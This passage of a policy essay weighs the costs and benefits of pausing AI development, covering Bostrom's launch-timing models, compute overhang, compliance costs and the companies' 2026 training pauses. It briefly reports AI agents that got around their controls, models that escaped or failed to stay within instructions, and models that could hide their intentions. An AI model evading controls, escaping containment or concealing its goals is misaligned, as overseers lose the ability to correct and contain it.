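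(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Governments can also launch later, so Bostrom's next model lets safety work reduce the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people keep dying of other causes. The best wait, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

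where p<sub>0</sub> is the risk today, m<sub>0</sub> is the present yearly death rate (1/40), m<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the formula gives zero or less, the model recommends launching at once. The version of the paper in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
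|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The results depend heavily on how people value the future. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8 months. That rises to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, but drops to zero if life after the launch would also be twice as good.

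Both opponents and supporters of a pause can cite this paper. By the same arithmetic, when the risk is 20%, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about two percentage points. In the AI Futures Project's illustration, described earlier, regulation cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%. If a one-year delay achieved that, and every takeover killed everyone, life expectancy in Bostrom's model would be about 820 years with the delay and 350 without it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a one-year delay would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

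Many people will also find it hard to accept that, when the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best choice under the model is to launch while there is still a 19% chance of killing everyone. This is partly because the model leaves out future generations. Bostrom notes that when he counted them in 2003, he found that even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely. He also says that the new models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

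### Weaker models to study, more chips in store

Safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong. Some opponents of a pause argue that it would confine this work to old models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. They add that the mostly theoretical safety research done before large language models existed achieved little.

Bostrom's fuller model reflects part of this argument. He assumes that safety work goes fastest just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, because researchers can then examine the actual system. In the model, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% over the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. At those rates, the first 1.3 years of a pause would cut the risk almost in half. The next five years, at the 5% rate, would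 cut the remaining risk by less than a quarter.

The best pause in this model is therefore short and late. If AGI is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then, the best pause once AGI exists is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But these results depend largely on the rates he assumes.

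The argument about weak models was also stronger in 2023. A pause today would leave researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4, and Amodei says they have barely had time to study these newer models. Waiting to pause until AGI exists is also risky, because the developer would have to keep the finished system contained and safe from theft for the whole pause, something OpenAI could not do with its agents in July 2026.

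A pause on training could also let unused computing power build up, which AI researchers call an *overhang*. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, the same budget buys 16 times as much after ten years. The largest training runs have lately grown about fivefold a year. If a company stopped training for two years but kept buying chips at the usual pace, its first run afterwards could be 25 times as large as its last, and better algorithms would add to the jump. The resulting model might be no more capable than one built without a pause, but it would arrive in one step instead of over two years. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, because society would have no chance to adapt to the models in between.

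Governments could make developers restart in stages, and a licence with a rising size limit would suit this well. They could also stop the build-up, as the data-centre moratorium would in the United States. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict both chips and research into algorithms. These two proposals are the most expensive and intrusive, while a pause on training alone costs less but leaves a larger overhang.

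### Would a pause ever end?

Opponents of an AI pause fear that it would become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered a three-month halt at its oldest nuclear power stations. Most never reopened, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. With AI, companies might have to prove that a new model was safe before the pause could end, and nobody knows how to prove that about a model that could hide its intentions. People who want to protect jobs, or who simply dislike AI, could also help keep the pause in place.

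Bostrom describes how this could happen unintentionally. People weigh immediate dangers much more than distant ones, so each time the launch date arrives they may decide to wait a little longer. He thinks the risk is greatest under a strict worldwide ban, because no country would be left to continue the work and show the others what they were missing.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear hard to understand. If AI is as valuable as its supporters think, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She also considers the stakes of too much regulation tiny compared with those of too little.

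Funding for AI could dry up during a pause, even if the law later allowed development to restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on surging investment, and that a pause would frighten investors and probably bring on an "AI winter". Only the slow improvement of chips would then continue. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs become 100 times bigger in about three years. If spending stayed flat and chips improved 1.3-fold a year, the same growth would take about 18 years. Better algorithms would shorten both periods.

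Grace's argument seems right about a broad pause with a clear end. Germany could replace nuclear power with coal, gas and wind, whereas nothing else offers what investors expect from advanced AI. Past AI winters also ended. But 18 years is a long delay for anyone who is ill now, so even a temporary pause can do great harm.

The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, and the proposed data-centre moratorium has no end date. Legislators who wanted only a pause could set an expiry date and require a new vote to extend it. Brookings predicted that companies would still struggle to plan hiring and research as the date approached, because they would not know whether the halt would end. Publishing the conditions for an extension would reduce that uncertainty but not remove it.

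### Who can afford the rules

Altman asked the Senate for licensing two months after the 2023 letter. The campaign group Americans for Prosperity replied that OpenAI could easily support a rule that its smaller rivals could not afford. The group's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* warned that a start-up might stay small on purpose to avoid the cost of compliance, and that officials could withhold licences to punish companies whose chatbots express unwelcome political views.

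Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, offers some evidence of the losses a broad rule can cause. It took effect in May 2018 and covers nearly any business that handles Europeans' personal data. The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model, they also estimated that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. That estimate doesn't count any gains in privacy.

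The GDPR also helped the largest companies, at least for a while. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for technology such as advertising and analytics tools. In the week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors, and concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%, which mostly benefited Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising.

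These studies are a reason to worry about rules that cover almost everyone, as Jayapal's charter might, but they are a poor guide to the effects of California's law or the FRONTIER Act, which would not cover a two-person app studio.

Official estimates of compliance costs also mostly concern other kinds of AI. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

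The cost to frontier developers can only be estimated roughly. If a company needed 50 specialists at $400,000 each and paid auditors $10 million a year, it would spend $30 million a year. That is 9% of yearly AI spending for a developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's lower spending test, $1 billion over three years, and 0.9% for one that only just met the test for very large developers, $10 billion over three years. The rule would favour the largest developers over medium-sized ones, although smaller developers might need fewer staff. A start-up that spends $50 million a year would pay nothing, but it would have a reason to stop growing just below the threshold, as Americans for Prosperity feared.

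A licence would also make companies wait, which a rich company can bear more easily than a poor one. A pause on the largest training runs, by contrast, would stop the leaders and let smaller companies catch up. But it could still concentrate power in the government. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security might move the most advanced work into the military, where the public would know less about it.

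### What the companies' own pauses cost

AI companies tried several limited pauses in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had halted some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around its controls, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests.

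Neither company appears to have published what this cost. The early pauses did not stop either from selling new products. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic released new Claude models on 1 and 22 September. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported at the end of the month that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, compared with a reported figure of over $40 billion in mid-August. Even if those figures are right, they reflect sales of models OpenAI had already trained, so the loss from a delayed model would show up later.

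Anthropic's reported computing contracts give an upper limit on the cost of a longer pause. If its $518 billion of commitments were spread evenly over ten years, the 80% it cannot cancel would come to about $41 billion a year. Leaving all that equipment idle for six weeks would waste nearly $5 billion. But Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks applied only to training its next model. It could still use the chips to serve customers or do safety research, so the true cost was probably a small fraction of that amount.

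A company can also limit its losses by making its pause conditional. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a version in which one company stops capability research, moves the staff to safety work and products, and starts training again if its rivals don't join. The company would define the pause to fit its own teams, which makes it less disruptive than an industry-wide rule. Irving concedes that the company would have to judge whether rivals had responded from ambiguous evidence, which companies are not used to acting on.

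These pauses are weak evidence about a compulsory halt of a year or more, because each company chose work it could spare and decided when to resume. They do suggest that even companies in a close race can tolerate stopping the riskiest training for a few weeks.

### Progress under the new laws

The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's law since January 2026. The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimated trend of 14 points a year since September 2024, so frontier progress did not visibly slow under the new rules. The rules also did not prevent the break-ins and escapes of 2026.

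The index does not show that targeted rules are harmless or that they are useless. Investment surged over the same period and could have hidden a slowdown. If the rules had reduced progress by a tenth, the best models' scores would have risen about a point and a half less in a year, a loss of five weeks of progress. That is hard to notice when scores jump with each new model. The index also measures only the best models, so it would not reflect a medium-sized developer giving up or a product reaching Europe months late. The European Commission could not fine makers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so for the first year companies had less reason to spend much on compliance.

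The incidents do not prove that the laws failed either. California's law mainly requires disclosure, and publishing a policy does not ensure that a test computer is disconnected from the internet. The laws may also have prevented accidents that nobody will hear about. Comparing developers just above and just below a threshold, before and after a law took effect, would be more informative, but so few companies are near the thresholds that the results might still be inconclusive.

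Stronger targeted rules that can keep a dangerous system from running will sometimes delay useful systems too. The index rises about 15 points a year, so a full stop as long as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between models would lose 2.5 to 3.7 points each time, though other work could continue and reduce the loss. An emergency order to suspend a model would also take it away from customers who use it harmlessly. The claim that targeted governance manages risk without slowing useful progress is therefore most plausible for disclosure duties, which did not stop the incidents of 2026.

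### Does campaigning for a pause hurt safety policy?

Some people who want stronger safety rules think the campaign for a pause is a mistake. Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, made this case in *Press Play To Continue*, a week after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill. He argues that a pause unites the populist left and right but repels the moderates whose votes a bill needs in the Senate. Moderates could condemn the pause to prove they weren't against technology, which would make them less likely to support other limits.

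Leicht is more worried that a badly designed pause might pass. An international treaty takes years, while politicians want a victory before the next election, so Congress might stop American development and leave the treaty for later. Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, where American voters have no say over them. Leicht prefers to start with transparency and protection for whistleblowers, then build a market for independent audits, and add narrow rules once the audits reveal what is missing.

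Campaigners often reply that a radical demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. Leicht thinks this argument fails for AI because no moderates were proposing a gentler version of the pause. Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the whole idea within hours of the bill's introduction, using phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First".

Later events count partly against him. The campaign for a pause did not prevent the bipartisan FRONTIER Act or the Senate's negotiations over a safety bill. It may not have caused them either, since the Hugging Face attack in July gave moderates a much stronger reason to act. Hendrycks's complaint that narrow rules had been blocked for years also suggests that the moderate route had a record of failure too.

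Leicht's warning about the form of a pause looks stronger, because the Sanders and Casar bill, which came six months later, would start its domestic pause without waiting for a treaty. Grace would probably accept that risk, since she thinks stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding excessive rules, and she doubts that involving the public is very dangerous. Her argument is persuasive if an American pause would substantially slow AI development worldwide. If developers elsewhere carried on, the United States would suffer most of the harms described here and gain only a few months.
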